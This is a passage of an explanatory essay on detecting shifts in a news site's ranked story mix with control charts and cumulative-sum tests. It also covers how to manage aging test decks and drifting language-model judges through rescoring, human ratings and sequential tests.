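A basic control chart plots the share every week and raises an alarm when it falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations either side of normal. Here the limits are 5.1 and 18.9 percent. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 observations, or once in seven years for weekly data.

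The chart is slow to detect small changes, though. If the true share falls to 10 percent, the alarm takes about 124 weeks on average, according to an exact calculation that counts whole slots. A bell curve with the same standard deviation as before gives only about 60 weeks, since each week has about a 1 in 60 chance of falling outside the limits. The exact figure is longer partly because a smaller share varies less.

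A cumulative-sum test is faster because it adds up small deviations. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes it as mainly a tool for gradual shifts. Each week the site converts the share into standard deviations from normal and updates two running totals:

*z* = (share − 12) / 2.3

low total = the larger of 0 and (last week's low total − *z* − 0.5)

high total = the larger of 0 and (last week's high total + *z* − 0.5)

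Both totals start at zero, and the alarm sounds when either one exceeds 4. The 0.5 is the allowance, which the site subtracts every week so that ordinary ups and downs don't accumulate. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift one wants to detect. A slip from 12 to 10 percent is 0.87 standard deviations, and half of that is close to the common default of 0.5.

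Here is an invented run of weeks after such a slip:

| Week | Slots for local government | Share (%) | Low total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 17 | 8.5 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 23 | 11.5 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 19 | 9.5 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 16 | 8.0 | 2.22 |
| 7 | 21 | 10.5 | 2.37 |
| 8 | 18 | 9.0 | 3.17 |
| 9 | 22 | 11.0 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 17 | 8.5 | 4.13 |

The alarm sounds in week 10, although the share never fell below 8 percent.

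SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a software manual page, has tables of how long such tests take on average. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the two-sided test takes 13.29 observations to detect a shift of 0.75 standard deviations and 8.38 to detect a shift of 1. A shift of 0.87 falls between them, at between ten and eleven weeks. When nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm every 168 weeks on average, more than twice as often as the three-sigma chart. Raising the threshold fixes this at little cost:

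| Test | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect a slip from 12 to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits | 370 | 60 or more |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 4 | 168 | 10 to 11 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | 465 | 13 to 14 |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 6 | 1,277 | 16 to 17 |

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the same figure of 465 for a threshold of 5. With that threshold, the cumulative-sum test beats the three-sigma chart on both measures.

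A site that watches 13 categories needs an even higher threshold, because each category can raise a false alarm. A threshold of 4 would produce a false alarm about every 13 weeks, and the staff would soon stop paying attention. A threshold of 6 would produce one about every two years.

All these figures are correct only if the slots are independent, which they usually are not. One council scandal can produce a report, a reaction and an analysis in the same week, and a ranker may keep a popular story in its slot for days. If slots came in groups of four that always shared a subject, the site would effectively be making 50 choices instead of 200, and the standard deviation would double to 4.6 points. If the site still used 2.3, with a threshold of 4, it would get a false alarm about every nine weeks. If it used 4.6, it would need about 34 weeks to detect the slip to 10 percent.

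The site should therefore measure the standard deviation from at least a year of its own pages, from a period when nobody changed the ranker. False alarms are also more common because neighbouring weeks resemble each other, for instance during a budget debate. The site could run the old data through the test to count the alarms it would have triggered, and raise the threshold if necessary.

Running an ordinary significance test every time new data arrive causes many more false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a 5 percent test after every new observation on streams of an AI judge's scores in which nothing had changed. The test gave a false alarm on 75 percent of the streams, because each repetition is another chance for one.

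### Deciding and measuring again

An alarm on the live page starts an investigation, because the cause may only be that the council met less often. The site first compares the page with the pool, then checks the change log, the deck results and the editors' blind scores.

One named person, who needs the authority to change the ranker or switch it off, then decides what to do. That person should know beforehand how many clicks the publisher is willing to give up to restore the intended mix. Otherwise the publisher may repeat Facebook's mistake of judging a correction by the score it was meant to correct. If nobody has decided by a set deadline, perhaps two weeks, the site should return to the last approved settings.

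If the decision is to accept the new mix, that mix becomes policy, recorded with a date and a name, and the editors update the written values and the normal share used in the test.

If the site corrects the ranker instead, it reruns the deck that day and resets both running totals to zero. The live page takes longer to assess. If the weekly standard deviation is 2.3 points, the average share over 12 weeks has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, small enough to tell a recovery to 12 percent from a share still at 10. The site should also check whether the faulty ranker has had lasting effects on readers because, as on X, people may keep following accounts they found under the old settings.

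### Test decks that age or leak

Old stories gradually become a poor test of a curator's judgment about today's news. They can also leak into training data. Each time a site tests a commercial model, it sends the stories to the provider, and they may already be on the web, where the developer of the next model could collect them. The new model might then score a story differently because it was trained on that story.

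Zhang and Yang (2026) report some evidence for this worry in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where they had successive versions of language models score machine learning research proposals. An older version of the Qwen model recognized 12 percent of the proposals, and its successor 29 percent. Across the two model families they analysed, the gap between old and new scores was larger for recognized proposals. But those proposals were also older and higher-scoring, so familiarity may not have been the cause. When Zhang and Yang disguised the titles, recognition fell from 29 to 3 percent, but the effect on the scores was too small to distinguish from zero.

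The site can replace 20 of its 100 stories every quarter. Before each switch, it scores the old and new stories with the current model on the same day. Any two neighbouring quarters share 80 stories. After five quarters none of the original stories remain, so for comparisons over longer periods the site has to link successive quarters through the stories they share, and each link adds some error.

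The site can also keep a reserve deck of similar, unpublished stories that it uses once a year. If scores change on the regular deck but not on the reserve, the model has probably become familiar with the regular one. The strictest protection would be to run an open-weight model on the site's own machines, but this works only if the same model ranks its news.

### AI judges that drift

A site may also use a language model to judge stories, for instance by labelling their subject or rating their political balance. The results depend heavily on which model it uses. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate 1,394 pairs of encyclopedia articles about politicians on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against to strongly biased in favour. DeepSeek rated 87 percent of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25 percent. A site that replaced DeepSeek with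 Claude could therefore seem much more biased even if its stories had not changed.

Replacing a judge with its own successor can also change which proposals rank highest. Zhang and Yang tested such updates in three families of open-weight models. After the update, 37 to 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent were different, depending on the family. Rescoring with the same version also changed the list, so some of this turnover was random. Beyond that, the update added 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

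The right remedy depends on what has changed:

| Change | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Scores move up or down but keep their order | Convert new scores to the old scale |
| Order | Items change places more than in repeated runs of one version | Score everything again with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Ability to discriminate | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

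The new Mistral version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one, so an editor who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on old items before it goes into use. They set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their data, though the test also gave a fitting diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models. A newsroom would have to run the test on news, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still distinguish between submissions when it reviewed computer code.

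An unannounced change is harder to handle, because a fall in the scores could come from the ranker or the judge. Li solves this by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already rated. The ranker's choices can't affect those items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

Li measures the evidence as winnings in an imaginary bet. A program starts with one unit and repeatedly bets part of its total that the gap has changed. If the judge is the same as before, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. Li runs a bet in each direction for every criterion and raises the threshold in proportion, so a judge with five criteria has ten bets, and one of them has to reach 200.

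When the scores of new material fall, Li's program attributes the fall to the judge if the alarm on the fixed items goes off before the main alarm or soon after it. The program was correct in all 60 runs in which one Gemini model replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to a stricter prompt, which also distorted the main scores. The fixed items need frequent rescoring, or their alarm may go off long after the main one. Li also tried a relative of the cumulative-sum test on the Gemini change, and it detected the change only 8 percent of the time, so a site should test its alarm on a known change of judge before relying on it.

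Fixed items can't reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because the material changes. If a town moves its planning decisions to a new regional agency, a judge with old instructions might label the agency's meetings as business news, while its scores on the fixed items would stay the same.

Detecting this requires fresh human ratings. Netflix collected about 300 a week during its tests. When agreement fell past a set threshold, it revised the judge's instructions, and a human reviewed the change. A local site could manage 30 ratings a week. If its editors and the judge normally agree on 90 percent of labels, a month's 120 ratings would usually be enough to notice a fall to 80 percent.

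A panel of judges helps when only one of them changes, but the site has to keep the same members because replacing one can shift the average.

### Values that ought to change

The routine treats the written values as the standard, but those values may be wrong. It would have flagged as a deviation the reporter Breed met who kept writing about Black Americans at a paper with no policy on the subject. It would also have flagged an editor who began to take complaints about the police more seriously. The routine favours the past if it requires a justification for every departure but none for keeping the old mix.

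An alarm doesn't require anyone to restore the old mix of stories. If the person in charge looks at the new stories and finds them better, they can change the policy instead. The routine may also help a good change last, because a written policy can stay in place after the reporter who started the change leaves.

But this doesn't remove the bias, because the alarm sounds only when something changes. If the site has always neglected tenants' complaints, the share for housing stays low, the totals stay near zero and nobody has to explain anything. The editors therefore need to review the values themselves separately, perhaps once a year, and give reasons for keeping the current mix as well as for changing it. Readers' complaints, dissent among the staff and subjects that other outlets cover would be useful evidence.

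The objection is stronger for people than for software. A reporter who departs from policy may have noticed something the policy doesn't account for, and can argue the case. Charting each reporter's choices every week might discourage such departures, so a newsroom would do better to chart the page as a whole. When a supplier's update moves council news down the page, editors have no comparable reason to presume that the change reflects better judgment, although they may still like the result.
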